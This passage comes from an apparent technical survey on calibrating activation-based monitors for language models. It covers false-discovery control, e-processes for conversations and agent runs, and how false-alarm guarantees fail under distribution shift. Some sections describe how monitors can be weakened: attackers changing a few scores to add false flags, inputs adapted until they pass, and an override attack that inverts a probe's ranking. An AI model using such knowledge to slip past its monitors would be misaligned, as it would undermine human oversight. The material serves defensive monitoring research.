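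The limit on the FDR holds under any dependence, and the proof takes a few lines. If e-BH flags R inputs, each has an e-value E of at least m/(αR), which means that 1/R ≤ αE/m. Every false flag adds 1/R to the share of false flags, so

share of false flags ≤ (α/m) · (sum of E over the normal inputs).

Each normal input's e-value averages at most 1, so the right-hand side averages at most αm₀/m. The proof only adds expectations, so it holds however the e-values depend on one another.

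It also doesn't depend on k being the largest possible. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) notes that the guarantee therefore covers any set of S inputs whose e-values all exceed m/(αS), and that nothing similar holds for p-values. For example, with 1,000 inputs and a 10% target, a reviewer could report only ten flags from one customer's account, provided each has an e-value above 1,000.

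*Carefree multiple testing with e-processes* (2025) notes that both forms of Benjamini-Hochberg, with and without the correction, are special cases of e-BH. In *Elementary proofs of several results on false discovery rate*, Wang (2022) gets the corrected form by converting each p-value into the points used to explain the correction to Simes' test, rescaling them to average 1, and applying e-BH.

A monitor can therefore also combine layers by averaging each input's e-values over them before looking across inputs. The average is itself an e-value, and e-BH can use it without a correction. The calibration requirement stays the same, because the conformal e-values described earlier never exceed n + 1.

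### Results that don't depend on one random split

Bashari and colleagues apply e-BH to e-values averaged over repeated random splits, so that the flagged inputs depend less on any one split.

Converting conformal p-values into e-values fails badly here. In the paper's simulations, with 1,000 calibration inputs and 1,000 test inputs, 100 of them anomalous, the power was "nearly zero". One of the paper's conversions, 1/√p − 1, shows why. Its value is at most 30.6 with this calibration set. At a 10% target false discovery rate, e-BH needs k e-values of at least 10,000/k, so it can't flag any inputs unless it flags at least 327.

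Their alternative builds the e-values from the whole batch. In each split, it finds a Benjamini-Hochberg threshold at a tenth of the target. Inputs below the threshold get 0, and inputs above it get (n + 1)/(C + 1), where C is the number of calibration scores above the threshold. By the counting argument above, the values for the normal inputs add up to m₀ on average. An individual value may average more than 1, so these are not strictly e-values, but the proof of e-BH uses only their sum. *A General Stability Approach to False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) calls them relaxed e-values.

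If the threshold lies above every calibration score, each input that passes gets an e-value of 1,001. An anomaly that passes in only two of ten splits then averages about 200, and e-BH flags it if at least 50 inputs average at least that much.

Averaging ten splits found more anomalies than a single split when the anomalies were strong, with less variable results, but found fewer when they were weak because different splits picked out different ones. On four real datasets, including network intrusions and card fraud, with 10% of the test inputs anomalous, ten splits had similar power to one and gave much more stable results. Those tests used a classifier trained to separate normal data from the unlabelled batch. Detectors fitted only to normal data, which most activation monitors use, were less stable before averaging. Bashari and colleagues averaged 70 splits for these detectors and still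 lost power.

### Counting anomalies without naming them

Knowing that a batch contains at least 50 anomalies, for example, may be enough to decide whether to investigate a possible coordinated attack. Closed testing can provide such a lower bound even when no single input is clearly anomalous.

The method tests every subset of the batch for at least one anomaly. It counts a subset as containing an anomaly only if the test rejects the no-anomaly hypothesis for that subset and for every larger subset containing it. The lower bound on the number of anomalies in the batch is the batch size, m, minus the size of the largest subset for which the test fails to reject that hypothesis.

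For example, suppose five inputs each have a p-value of 0.15, and the calibration set is so large that the p-values are practically independent. At a 10% target, Benjamini-Hochberg flags none of them. Fisher's method at the 10% level doesn't reject any single input or any pair, since two p-values of 0.15 give a statistic of 7.59 and the threshold is 7.78. Three give 11.38 against a threshold of 10.64, so it rejects every group of three, and it also rejects every larger group. With 90% confidence, then, at most two of the inputs are normal and at least three are anomalous.

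The confidence comes from testing one subset, the one that contains exactly the normal inputs. A valid test at the 10% level has at least a 90% chance of not rejecting it. If the test doesn't reject it, the bound can't exceed the true number of anomalies. The bounds for all smaller groups then hold too, so an investigator may look at the data before choosing which group to bound.

A batch of m inputs has 2^m subsets, but shortcuts make the calculation practical. With Simes' test, computing time grows only slightly faster than m. *Collective Outlier Detection and Enumeration with Conformalized Closed Testing* reports experiments on batches of 10,000 simulated particle collision events, where the bounds were much more informative than the number of events Benjamini-Hochberg flagged.

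A test based on the average p-value works best when weak anomalies are numerous. Across a million requests, the sum of the p-values varies by chance with a standard deviation of at least 289, while ten anomalies lower it by about 5 at most, so the test could not reliably detect them.

### When someone changes a few scores

Under Benjamini-Hochberg, the cutoff for each input depends on all the other p-values, so an attacker who changes a few scores can also change which other inputs are flagged. Chen, Szechtman and Seri (2025) measured this effect on card transactions in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Benjamini Hochberg*. Each test batch had 900 genuine transactions and 100 fraudulent ones, and the target false discovery rate was 10%. Without an attack, 8% to 9% of flags were false. The share rose to 17% when the attacker changed five scores, 23% with ten and 31% with twenty.

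Changing ten scores raised the average number of flags from 56 to 73. So most of the extra flags were probably the changed transactions, which a fixed threshold would also have flagged.

The procedure is more fragile when anomalies are weak. In simulations with 100 anomalies among 1,000 inputs, changing a single score raised the share of false flags to 14% when the anomalies were two standard deviations above normal, and to 75% when they were one. In the weaker case the procedure usually flags nothing, so one false flag can be the only flag. The attacker in these experiments knew which inputs were normal, but Chen, Szechtman and Seri expect nearly the same results without that knowledge when anomalies are rare.

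### Features within one input

The same procedures can be applied to the features of a single input to suggest what is strange about it. The null hypothesis for each feature is that its value follows that feature's distribution on normal inputs, regardless of the other features.

The rank-based p-value of a sparse autoencoder latent reflects how rarely the latent is active more than how strongly. A latent that is active on one normal input in a thousand has a p-value of about 0.001 or less whenever it is active, even weakly. If a latent was never active on the calibration inputs, any activity gives it the smallest possible p-value.

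As with layers, the theorem about shared calibration sets doesn't cover several p-values from one input. Latents tend to be active together if they represent the same topic and to exclude each other if they represent different topics. An engineer without a proof of PRDS therefore needs either e-BH or the Benjamini-Yekutieli factor, which is about 10.3 for 16,384 latents.

With all-or-nothing e-values, e-BH can need much less calibration data. Suppose there are 8,191 calibration inputs and the target false discovery rate is 10%. A latent's e-value is 8,192 if its value exceeds all the calibration values, and 0 otherwise. E-BH then flags the latents with nonzero e-values if there are at least 20 of them. The corrected Benjamini-Hochberg procedure would need 206 with the same data.

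On a normal input, each latent exceeds all its calibration values with probability at most 1/8,192, so at most two latents do so on average. By Markov's inequality, a normal input reaches the cutoff of 20 such latents at most 10% of the time, however the latents depend on each other. The corrected procedure has an advantage only with more data, when it can also count latents that exceed all but a few of their calibration values.

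A 10% limit for each input is loose for a monitor, because it would allow the procedure to falsely name features on 100,000 of every million normal requests. Running the procedure only on requests that an activation monitor has flagged doesn't solve this. The normal requests in that group were flagged because their activations looked strange, so the procedure could falsely name features on nearly all of them. The limit still applies to requests that an investigator picks at random or for reasons unrelated to their activations. For flagged requests, the named features are better treated as leads to investigate.

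### Testing whether a feature is related to a task

Researchers also control the FDR when selecting autoencoder latents that are related to a label. In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) used 4,096 labelled sentences to test which latents of the small language model Pythia-70M are related to whether a film review is positive or negative. The null hypothesis for a latent is that it adds no information about the label once the other latents are known.

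The method uses knockoffs, which are artificial copies of the latents that imitate the correlations among the originals and are generated without using the labels. A classifier then learns to predict the label from the originals and copies together. For each latent, the statistic W is the size of the original's weight in the classifier minus the size of its copy's weight. For an irrelevant latent, W is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the number of strongly negative values indicates how many of the strongly positive ones are false discoveries. The negative values serve the same purpose as the calibration scores in the counting form of Benjamini-Hochberg.

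At a target false discovery rate of 10%, the method selected 129 of the 512 most active latents. Enkhbayar concludes that the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations, but failing to reject a null hypothesis doesn't show that it is true. An unselected latent can track sentiment closely but add no information beyond another latent that it duplicates.

The FDR guarantee is also doubtful. It requires copies that match the joint distribution of the latents, but Enkhbayar generates them from a Gaussian model. Autoencoder latents are often exactly zero and otherwise positive, and Gaussian copies can't reproduce this pattern. An irrelevant latent and its copy may therefore not be equally likely to get the larger weight.

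Even with perfect copies, the result would describe how the latents relate to a label across a whole dataset, not whether any particular review was anomalous. An engineer with labelled examples of a known kind of anomaly could still use knockoffs to choose a detector's input latents, then calibrate the detector on fresh normal inputs.

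## What changes when a conversation or traffic stream is checked repeatedly?

A monitor on a language model usually checks more than once, such as after every turn of a conversation, at every step of an agent's task, or on every request in a stream of traffic. False alarms then compound over time, as they do over layers. If each check has a 5% false alarm rate and the checks are independent, a normal conversation passes all ten of its checks with probability 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.599, so the chance of at least one false alarm is 40.1%. With twenty checks, it is 64.2%. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, notes that this chance can be anywhere from 5% to 50% over ten checks if we don't know how the checks depend on each other.

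A Bonferroni correction divides the permitted rate among the checks, but the engineer often doesn't know how many there will be. Giving half the permitted rate to the first check, a quarter to the second and so on works for any number of checks, but the thresholds soon become too small to be practical. At a 5% target, the tenth check would have a threshold of about 0.00005, and a conformal p-value can be that small only with at least 20,479 calibration inputs.

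### Naming the unit

A 5% false alarm rate can refer to tokens, turns, conversations or whole tasks, and these are very different guarantees. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) tests detectors that score each token of interactions with a median length of about 19,000 tokens. At that length, even a 0.01% false alarm rate per token would produce about two false alarms per interaction on average. The study sets its thresholds by the share of whole interactions flagged, because one false flag can interrupt a harmless session.

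For agents, the unit may be larger than one run. In a test on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which tool results contain malicious instructions, Gao counts ten attempts at the same task as one unit. If the system retries tasks, a threshold calibrated on single attempts would give too many false alarms per task.

### Calibrating the highest score

To control false alarms per conversation, an engineer can treat the conversation as a single input:

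1. Run the monitor on n complete normal conversations, without stopping any of them at an alarm.
2. Record the highest score in each conversation.
3. Set the threshold from these n maxima, exactly as for a single score.

A new conversation crosses the threshold at some turn only if its highest score does, so the usual guarantee covers the whole conversation. *Detect Early, Escalate Rarely* (2026) uses the same argument for detecting AI-generated video. Because a running maximum never falls, a threshold set at a quantile of its final value limits false alarms at every earlier moment. Only the conversations need to be exchangeable, so turns within a conversation can depend on each other in any way. If each turn's score combines many layers, one calibration covers all the layers and turns.

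Each conversation counts as only one calibration input, however long it is. Guaranteeing a 5% limit with 95% confidence therefore requires at least 59 normal conversations, and a 10% limit requires at least 29. In one of Gao's tests, on a browser agent, the calibration data contained only 23 independent normal tasks. No threshold could meet either limit, so the monitor never raised an alarm. Gao reports this as an abstention, not as a false alarm rate of zero.

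The guarantee also averages over conversation lengths. Suppose half of all normal conversations have two turns and half have 20, with false alarms independent between turns. A threshold that gives an overall false alarm rate of 5% then flags about 0.9% of the short conversations and 9.1% of the long ones. Calibrating separately by length would require knowing the length in advance.

On AgentDojo, Gao used 100 tasks to calibrate a monitor with a 10% limit on the false alarm rate. The threshold should have kept that rate below 8.9% with 95% confidence, but the monitor raised false alarms on 14 of 75 test tasks, or 18.7%. If the calibration and test tasks had come from the same distribution, the probability of 14 or more false alarms would have been only 0.17%, so Gao concludes that the distributions differed. At the 5% limit, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.92 detected none of the 38 tasks with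 a successful attack.

### Betting on a stream

A traffic stream may run for months, and an engineer can't collect many complete normal streams to calibrate on. An e-process instead accumulates evidence as a series of bets. The sceptic starts with one dollar and stakes everything on each new input. The payoff per dollar, Eₜ, must average at most 1 if the input is normal, given everything seen so far. After t inputs, the sceptic's wealth is

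Wₜ = E₁ · E₂ · … · Eₜ.

Given the past, the next bet can't increase the expected wealth. Vovk and Wang call e-values with this property sequential.

The monitor raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 1/a. Ville's inequality, which *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* traces to Ville's work in 1939, limits the chance of this ever happening on normal traffic:

P(Wₜ ≥ 1/a for some t) ≤ a.

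To see why, suppose the sceptic stops betting as soon as the wealth reaches 1/a, and keeps the money. Not betting counts as a fair bet with a payoff of 1, so the expected wealth is still at most 1 at every later time. By Markov's inequality, the sceptic holds at least 1/a with probability at most a. *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) gives the everyday example that, in a sequence of fair bets, the chance of ever doubling your money is at most one half.

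An engineer can therefore check the wealth after every input, stop whenever the evidence seems strong enough, or continue for longer than planned. Allowing this makes the threshold conservative. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows that the threshold can be lower if the engineer commits to a maximum number of checks, but the guarantee may not hold if monitoring continues past that maximum.

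The condition "given the past" often fails within a conversation. Suppose a detector flags every turn in 5% of normal conversations and no turns in the rest. A payoff of 6 for a flagged turn and 0.74 for any other averages about 1 at each turn considered on its own. But three flagged turns bring the wealth to 216, so a monitor with a threshold of 100 has a false alarm rate of 5% instead of at most 1%. *Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models* (2026) acknowledges this gap in its token-by-token monitor. The monitor's baseline is estimated from average behaviour on healthy outputs, but the signal is correlated over time, so Ville's bound may not hold. Calibrating the maximum is usually safer for turns in one conversation, while e-processes are better suited to streams of unrelated requests.

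### Layers within a step, steps over time

With several layers, the engineer can average the layers' e-values at each step and multiply the averages across steps. This is valid if each layer's e-value is valid given the earlier steps of all layers.

Averaging e-values across layers before multiplying over steps can hide an anomaly that stays in one layer. Suppose one of 32 layers has an e-value of 6 at every step and the rest have 0.74. The average is 0.90, so the wealth keeps shrinking. It is also valid to keep a separate running product for each layer and average the products. After five steps, the anomalous layer's product is 7,776, which contributes 243 to the average, enough for an alarm at a threshold of 100.

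When the anomaly moves between layers, it is better to average the layers' e-values at each step before multiplying across steps. For example, if two layers alternate so that one has an e-value of 6 while the other has 0.74, this method raises an alarm at step 4. Multiplying each layer's e-values across steps and then averaging the two products takes until step 7.

All-or-nothing conformal e-values need another change, because a single zero makes the product zero forever. The sceptic can instead stake a fraction λ of the wealth at each step, which multiplies the wealth by 1 − λ + λEₜ. The fraction may depend on earlier inputs but not on the current one. *Merging sequential e-values via martingales* (2020) proves that every admissible way of merging sequential e-values is a betting strategy of this general kind.

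A long normal period also makes later anomalies harder to detect. With payoffs of 6 and 0.74, 100 normal inputs, five of them flagged, reduce the wealth to about two billionths of a dollar. It then takes 14 flagged inputs in a row to reach 100, compared with three at the start. *SafeDream* (2026), a detector of jailbreaks spread over several turns, avoids this problem with a CUSUM statistic, which adds up each turn's risk above a baseline and is reset to zero whenever it would fall below zero. But this sum isn't an e-process, so its threshold needs separate calibration, for example on the highest sums reached in complete normal conversations.

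Another solution is to divide the starting dollar among bets that begin at different times, which preserves Ville's bound. If we split it equally among 1,000 bets, one starting at each of the first 1,000 inputs, seven flagged inputs in a row are enough to raise an alarm at any point in that period. *Reference-Null Calibrated Thresholds for E-Processes with Applications to Conformal Martingales* (2026) studies a restart mixture of this kind.

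### SCOPE

*SCOPE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies an e-process to the internal activations of language models. The setting is a service that should answer one kind of request, such as travel questions, and reject others before generating a reply.

SCOPE trains a linear classifier at each layer to separate normal requests from a known kind of out-of-scope request, then keeps the layer with the highest AUROC on held-out examples of that kind. It then calibrates a threshold on M fresh normal requests, with a target false alarm rate ε of 5%. The chosen layer and threshold form a gate, which rejects any request that scores above the threshold.

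The e-process tests whether the gate rejects requests in a stream more often than it should on normal traffic. Let Rₜ be 1 if the gate rejects request t and 0 otherwise. Let b = ε + 1/(M + 1) be the baseline rejection rate and p₁ a higher rate chosen in advance. The payoff is

Eₜ = (p₁/b)^Rₜ · ((1 − p₁)/(1 − b))^(1 − Rₜ).

If the gate rejects with probability b given the past, this averages p₁ + (1 − p₁) = 1. If the probability is lower, the average is also lower, because a rejection gives a larger value than an acceptance.

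By default, p₁ is 0.30 and the alarm threshold is 100. With a large calibration set, b is close to 0.05, which gives the payoffs of 6 and 0.74 used above. The wealth then grows in the long run only if the gate rejects more than about 15% of requests, so the test would usually miss a steady rejection rate of 10%, which is twice the baseline.

Li and colleagues tested seven models: Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, OLMo-2-7B, Falcon-7B and three sizes of Qwen2.5. They used six kinds of stream, each with five random data splits and 20 shuffled orders per split. The table compares the linear score with the Mahalanobis distance at the same chosen layer. An alarm here means the wealth reached 100.

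| Normal requests | Stream | Linear: rejected | Linear: streams with alarm | Mahalanobis: rejected | Mahalanobis: streams with alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Translation sentences | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Newsgroup posts | Sentence pairs from another task | 40% | 85% | 0% | 0% |
| Travel questions | Banking questions | 94% | 100% | 92% | 100% |
| Some banking intents | Other banking intents | 4% | 1% | 18% | 76% |
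| Some banking intents | Paraphrases of normal requests | 13% | 40% | 100% | 100% |
| Film reviews | More film reviews | 6% | 2% | 5% | 1% |

On translation sentences, all seven models gave nearly perfect AUROCs and reliable alarms. In the second row, the Mahalanobis distance had the higher AUROC (0.84 against 0.75) but rejected almost nothing at the calibrated threshold.

An alarm on the paraphrases is statistically correct but probably unwelcome, since the service should still answer them. On normal film reviews, the linear gate raised alarms on 2% of streams, above the 1% limit. This doesn't establish a violation, because the 100 streams reuse the same requests in different orders and so are far from independent.

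### Reusing one calibration set

A more basic problem is that SCOPE does not prove everything an engineer wants to know. The gate compares every request with the same calibration set, so an unlucky draw of that set makes it reject too many normal requests for as long as it runs.

Suppose there are 100 calibration inputs and the gate rejects anything above the fifth-highest score. By the Beta law, its true rejection rate on normal traffic varies between calibration sets and averages just under 5%. Let b be 0.05 and p₁ be 0.10, so that each rejection doubles the wealth and each acceptance multiplies it by 0.947. The wealth grows in the long run if the true rate exceeds 7.2%, which happens for about 14% of calibration sets. At a true rate of 8%, it typically reaches 100 after about 800 normal inputs. The proof of the false alarm bound requires a true rate of at most 5%, and about 44% of calibration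 sets give a higher rate.

Conformal p-values don't prevent this, because their guarantee is marginal and doesn't hold conditional on past results. Early rejections suggest that the threshold is too low, so further rejections are more likely. In this example, if the gate has rejected s of t normal inputs, it rejects the next one with probability (5 + s)/(101 + t). After 10 rejections in 100 inputs, this is 7.5%. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) also notes that valid p-values from a reused calibration set don't provide an anytime guarantee.

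SCOPE's theorem still holds because its null hypothesis is that the gate's actual rejection rate, given the past, is at most b, not that the traffic is normal. If by bad luck a gate rejects 8% of normal requests and b is lower than that, the hypothesis is false and the alarm is correct. But the alarm shows only that the gate rejects too often, not that the traffic contains anomalies.

For an alarm to be evidence of anomalies, the engineer can set b to an upper confidence bound on the rate at which the gate rejects normal inputs. With a gate at the fifth-highest of 100 calibration scores, the 95% bound is 8.9%. If normal inputs are independent, a monitor with b = 0.089 and an alarm threshold of 100 raises a false alarm with probability at most 6%, which allows 5% for an unlucky calibration set and 1% for the bets. With p₁ = 0.30, a stream in which the gate rejects half the requests then takes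 about 10 requests to trigger an alarm, instead of about 6. More calibration data shortens this delay by lowering the bound, which is 5.4% with 10,000 calibration inputs and a gate at the 500th-highest score.

Alternatively, the engineer can measure the gate's rejection rate on fresh normal inputs. *Conformal Tradeoffs* (2026) explains why the calibration inputs can't be used for this. Exactly four of the 100 calibration scores lie above the fifth-highest, whatever the true rate. If the gate rejects 50 of 1,000 fresh inputs, the 95% upper confidence bound on the true rate is about 6.3%.

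Another fix is to add each new input to the calibration set after testing it. Angelopoulos and colleagues explain that, with random tie-breaking, the resulting p-values are independent and uniform on normal traffic. Bets on them are therefore valid. An engineer can also simulate these p-values exactly with random numbers, and *Reference-Null Calibrated Thresholds* uses such simulations to set alarm thresholds. However, anomalies also join the calibration set, so a persistent anomaly gradually comes to look normal.

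### Monitors for agents and conversations

Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, combine an e-process with calibration of the maximum. They monitor agents that solve problems step by step, using a verifier, a model that scores each step. Here the normal case is a run that ends in a correct answer. After each step, they compute

Wₜ = (probability of the scores so far in failed runs) / (probability of the same scores in successful runs).

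The ratio of the scores' probability in failed runs to their probability in successful runs is an e-process if both probabilities are known exactly, even when steps depend on each other. Each new score multiplies the ratio by a factor that, given the earlier scores, averages at most 1 over successful runs. Sadhuka and colleagues also prove that the average logarithm of this ratio grows fastest among e-processes on failed runs.

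In practice, the ratio has to be estimated with classifiers, so Ville's threshold may not be valid. The threshold is therefore set from the highest ratio in each successful calibration run. The results below are for HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, at a 40% target.

| Method | False alarm rate | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier score, uncalibrated | 60% | 84% |
| Estimated ratio, variant of Ville's threshold | 41% | 84% |
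| Estimated ratio, calibrated maximum | 31% | 78% |
| Verifier score, calibrated maximum | 12% | 36% |

A 40% target is very loose for a safety monitor, but the comparison shows how much the choice of score can matter when calibration is sound. On mathematics problems at a 30% target, the calibrated ratio stopped failed runs after an average of 5.5 steps, while every alternative took at least 6.8.

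Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, found less benefit from the ratio. They compared a single calibrated threshold on the verifier's score with both versions of E-valuator. On mathematics problems, the single threshold had about the same power as the calibrated ratio. The E-valuator version with Ville's threshold exceeded its false alarm targets of 5% and 10% for one of the two models.

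The single threshold flagged wrong solutions about halfway through, while the ratio methods flagged them much later. Schirmer and colleagues measure delay differently from Sadhuka and colleagues, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Schirmer and colleagues average only over the failures each monitor catches, so a monitor that also catches difficult cases late can appear slower. They also found that the choice of verifier matters more than the choice of statistical method. Replacing the verifier with the model's own token probabilities reduced power from over 90% to about 50% at a target near 30%.

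*Doomed from the Start* (2026) calibrates, over whole runs, a monitor that reads activations. The monitor stops agent runs that seem likely to fail, and the calibration limits the share of successful runs it stops by mistake. Across 20 random seeds, the average share of successful runs it kept was within one standard deviation of the target in every configuration.

Qian and colleagues monitor a stream of jailbreak prompts for a new attack method. Their null hypothesis is that the prompts come from one of several known methods. For each known method, they compute a conformal p-value from the Mahalanobis distance of the model's activations, and they raise an alarm only if the evidence rules out every known method. Their detector Persist-3 averages −ln p over the last ten prompts and requires three high averages in a row. Two alternatives accumulate evidence over the whole stream, one with raw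 p-values and the other with p-values corrected for chance variation in the calibration set. In streams of 1,000 prompts, the new method appeared at prompt 501.

| Detector | False alarms on streams from one known method | New methods detected |
|---|---|---|
| Persist-3 | 0 of 1,835 | 46% |
| Whole stream, corrected p-values | 0 of 1,835 | 65% |
| Whole stream, raw p-values | 8 of 1,835 | 72% |

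Eight false alarms in 1,835 streams is 0.4%, within the study's 1% limit. But Qian and colleagues chose every threshold from validation streams, so these results don't show that raw p-values would be safe with a threshold taken from Ville's inequality. Persist-3 has a proven bound on false alarms at any fixed time, but the chosen threshold doesn't guarantee a particular false-alarm rate over the stream. Its advantage is that it discards everything older than 12 prompts.

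*Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) calibrates on malicious conversations rather than harmless ones, so it can bound the share of attacks that get through but not the share of harmless conversations stopped. The calibration set can be small, but a guarantee of stopping 95% of attacks needs at least 19 malicious conversations. With fewer, the only valid rule is to stop every conversation at the start.

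This reversal also changes how to combine detectors. For a bound on missed attacks, stopping when any detector crosses its threshold needs no correction, because an extra detector can only catch more attacks, but requiring all of them to agree needs a Bonferroni correction. For a bound on false alarms, stopping when any detector crosses its threshold is the rule that needs the correction.

In tests with thresholds that stopped 5% of harmless conversations, Zhang and colleagues' method let through 12.5% of simulated attacks on a Gemini model prompted to comply. On conversations built from human-written attack prompts, again with a model prompted to comply, it let through 47.2%, compared with 56.2% for the best existing classifier.

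## What is left of the guarantee when deployment data differ from calibration data?

Every bound on false alarms given so far assumes that a new normal input is exchangeable with the calibration inputs. This assumption can fail in several ways in deployment.

The mix of normal inputs may change. When a service opens in a new country, or its customers start asking about a new product, ordinary requests may no longer resemble the ones the engineer collected. The monitor that flagged 98.4% of harmless Swahili conversations is an extreme case.

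The network may change too. Fine-tuning or compressing it alters its activations, so the old calibration scores come from a network no longer in use. An engineer who kept the inputs can run them through the new model, refit the detectors and recalibrate.

Calibration inputs may also be correlated. Suppose 1,000 calibration conversations come from 20 customers and, in the worst case, all 50 conversations from one customer get the same score. A conversation from a new customer scores above all 1,000 with probability 1/21, so a monitor with a 1% target has a false alarm rate of 4.8%. A multiplicity correction makes the relative error worse. With 10,000 conversations from the same 20 customers, a layer with a threshold of 0.0003 still gives false alarms 4.8% of the time, about 160 times the intended rate.

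The calibration set may contain anomalies that nobody noticed, a problem with its own section below.

Finally, people react to the monitor. An attacker who adapts inputs until they pass reduces power, which never had a guarantee, but ordinary users can also raise the false alarm rate. Suppose 100 requests produce one false alarm, and that user sends the request twice more and triggers it each time. There are now three false alarms in 102 requests, and the rate has risen from 1% to 2.9%. The standard correction for a changed distribution doesn't cover this case because, as *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) explains, it assumes that the new distribution doesn't depend on which calibration data the engineer drew.

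An attack can also change the scores of normal behaviour. Bhandari and Lingthep (2026), in *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, trained linear classifiers on agents' activations in ordinary runs to detect incorrect tool calls. Normal behaviour here is a correct call, which can also occur during an attack. For Qwen2.5-14B, the AUROC was 0.695 in ordinary runs, and 0.702 and 0.731 under two kinds of attack. Under a third, system override, it fell to 0.431, so the classifier tended to rank correct calls as more suspicious than incorrect ones. Under the same attack, using the model's uncertainty about the tokens of its tool call as the score still gave an AUROC of 0.758. Recalibrating the classifier on runs under attack would restore the false alarm bound but would not correct the ranking.

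### How far the false alarm rate can rise

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. Let P be the distribution of normal scores at calibration time, Q their distribution in deployment, and d the distance between P and Q. Suppose the calibration set puts the alarm threshold at T. For a new input that is independent of this set, exceeding T is a single event, so

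Q(score > T) ≤ P(score > T) + d.

Averaged over calibration sets, the first term on the right is at most the target α, so the false alarm rate in deployment is at most α + d. Likewise, a calibration-conditional bound of α becomes α + d, with the same confidence.

The bound is nearly exact if the new inputs all trigger alarms. Suppose 5% of normal traffic switches to a language that the monitor always flags. Then d is at most 5%, and a false alarm rate of 1% rises to 0.95 × 1% + 5% = 5.95%, just below the bound of 6%.

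The guarantee depends only on the distribution of the final score. Every event about the score is also an event about the activations, so the distance between the calibration and deployment distributions of the score can't exceed the distance between those of the activations. The score distance may be much smaller if the score doesn't depend on whatever changed. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022) stress this point in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* because high-dimensional data can differ greatly while a one-number summary hardly changes.

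The bound is often loose when the target false-alarm rate is low. If normal scores are standard Gaussian in calibration and their mean rises by half a standard deviation in deployment, the total variation distance d between the two distributions is 0.197. For a monitor calibrated to a 1% false-alarm rate, the bound is then 20.7%, while the actual rate is 3.4%. The bound is also hard to use numerically, because an engineer with enough known-normal deployment inputs to estimate d could recalibrate on them instead.

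### Why multiplicity corrections are fragile

A Bonferroni correction moves each threshold further into the tail, where the same shift has a larger relative effect. The next table assumes independent Gaussian scores, a 1% overall target and a rise of half a standard deviation in every score.

| Number of tests | Threshold per test | Rate per test after the shift | Increase | Overall false alarm rate |
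|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 3.4% | 3.4 times | 3.4% |
| 32 | 0.031% | 0.17% | 5.6 times | 5.4% |
| 16,384 | 0.000061% | 0.00067% | 11 times | 10% |

Calibrating the maximum directly doesn't help here, because with independent layers its threshold is almost the same as Bonferroni's. Calibrating the sum is much worse. When 32 independent layers each shift by half a standard deviation, their sum shifts by 0.5 × √32 = 2.8 standard deviations of the sum, and a monitor calibrated to flag 1% of normal inputs flags 69% of them. This happens because the sum is highly sensitive to faint shifts that appear at every layer, whether they come from an anomaly or from harmless drift.

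Dependence between layers can reduce the damage from a shift between calibration and deployment data. If the 32 layers are identical, Bonferroni's false alarm rate rises from 0.03% to 0.17%, still well below the 1% target. Direct calibration starts at the target, so the same shift raises its rate to 3.4%.

An e-process on a stream can fail completely, because it keeps accumulating evidence. Suppose the sceptic's payoff for a score z is exp(0.5z − 0.125), which is fair for standard Gaussian scores. After the same shift, the logarithm of the wealth grows by 0.125 per input on average, and the wealth typically reaches a threshold of 100 after about 37 normal inputs.

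### Giving recent inputs more weight

If the distribution drifts gradually, recent calibration inputs are more relevant than old ones. Barber and colleagues give each calibration input a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, fixed in advance, and the new input a weight of 1. Their method produces prediction intervals, but the equivalent p-value for a new score S is

p = (1 + total weight of calibration scores at least as large as S) / (1 + total weight of all calibration scores).

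They prove that the error rate exceeds its target by at most

(w₁d₁ + … + wₙdₙ) / (1 + w₁ + … + wₙ),

where dᵢ is the total variation distance between the whole sequence of scores and the same sequence with the new score and the i-th score swapped. The result holds for any joint distribution. If the inputs are exchangeable, swapping changes nothing, so every dᵢ is 0 and the weights don't affect validity. If the inputs are independent, dᵢ is at most twice the distance between the distributions of the two inputs.

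For example, suppose the inputs are independent and the distance between the new input and the one from k steps ago is 0.0002k. With 1,000 equally weighted calibration inputs, the bound on the excess is 20 percentage points. If the weights instead shrink by 1% with each step into the past, the bound falls to about 4 points, which is still large for a monitor with a 1% target.

Weights that decay with age also limit how small a p-value can be. With a decay factor of 0.99, the total weight never exceeds 100, so no p-value can fall below 0.01, however long the history is. Reaching the Bonferroni threshold for 32 layers at a 1% target would require a factor of at least 0.9997, and old data would then lose weight very slowly.

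On records of Australian electricity use, Barber and colleagues found that the coverage of ordinary conformal intervals fell well below its 90% target over a long period, while the coverage of the weighted ones stayed close to it. They also point out that, without further assumptions, nobody can know in advance whether drift will cause too many errors or too few. The false alarm rate rises or falls with the variability of normal scores.

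### Correcting a known shift

Sometimes the engineer knows how the normal inputs have changed. Let w(x) be the ratio between how common an input x is among normal inputs in deployment and how common it was in calibration. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, used this ratio to correct prediction intervals. Jin and Candès (2023), in *Model-free selective inference under covariate shift via weighted conformal p-values*, developed the corresponding p-values. For a new input X with score S, the weighted conformal p-value is

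p = (w(X) + sum of w(Xᵢ) over calibration inputs with Sᵢ ≥ S) / (w(X) + sum of w(Xᵢ) over all calibration inputs).

With equal weights, this is the ordinary conformal p-value. Multiplying every weight by the same constant doesn't change the p-value, so the engineer needs to know the ratio only up to a constant factor.

To see why the formula works, suppose we know the n + 1 inputs but not which is new. If they are exchangeable, each is equally likely to be the new one. After the shift, the chance that an input is the new one is proportional to its weight, because the new input comes from the deployment distribution and the others come from the calibration distribution. The inputs that would get a p-value of at most t together have at most a fraction t of the total weight, so the probability that the new input is among them is at most t.

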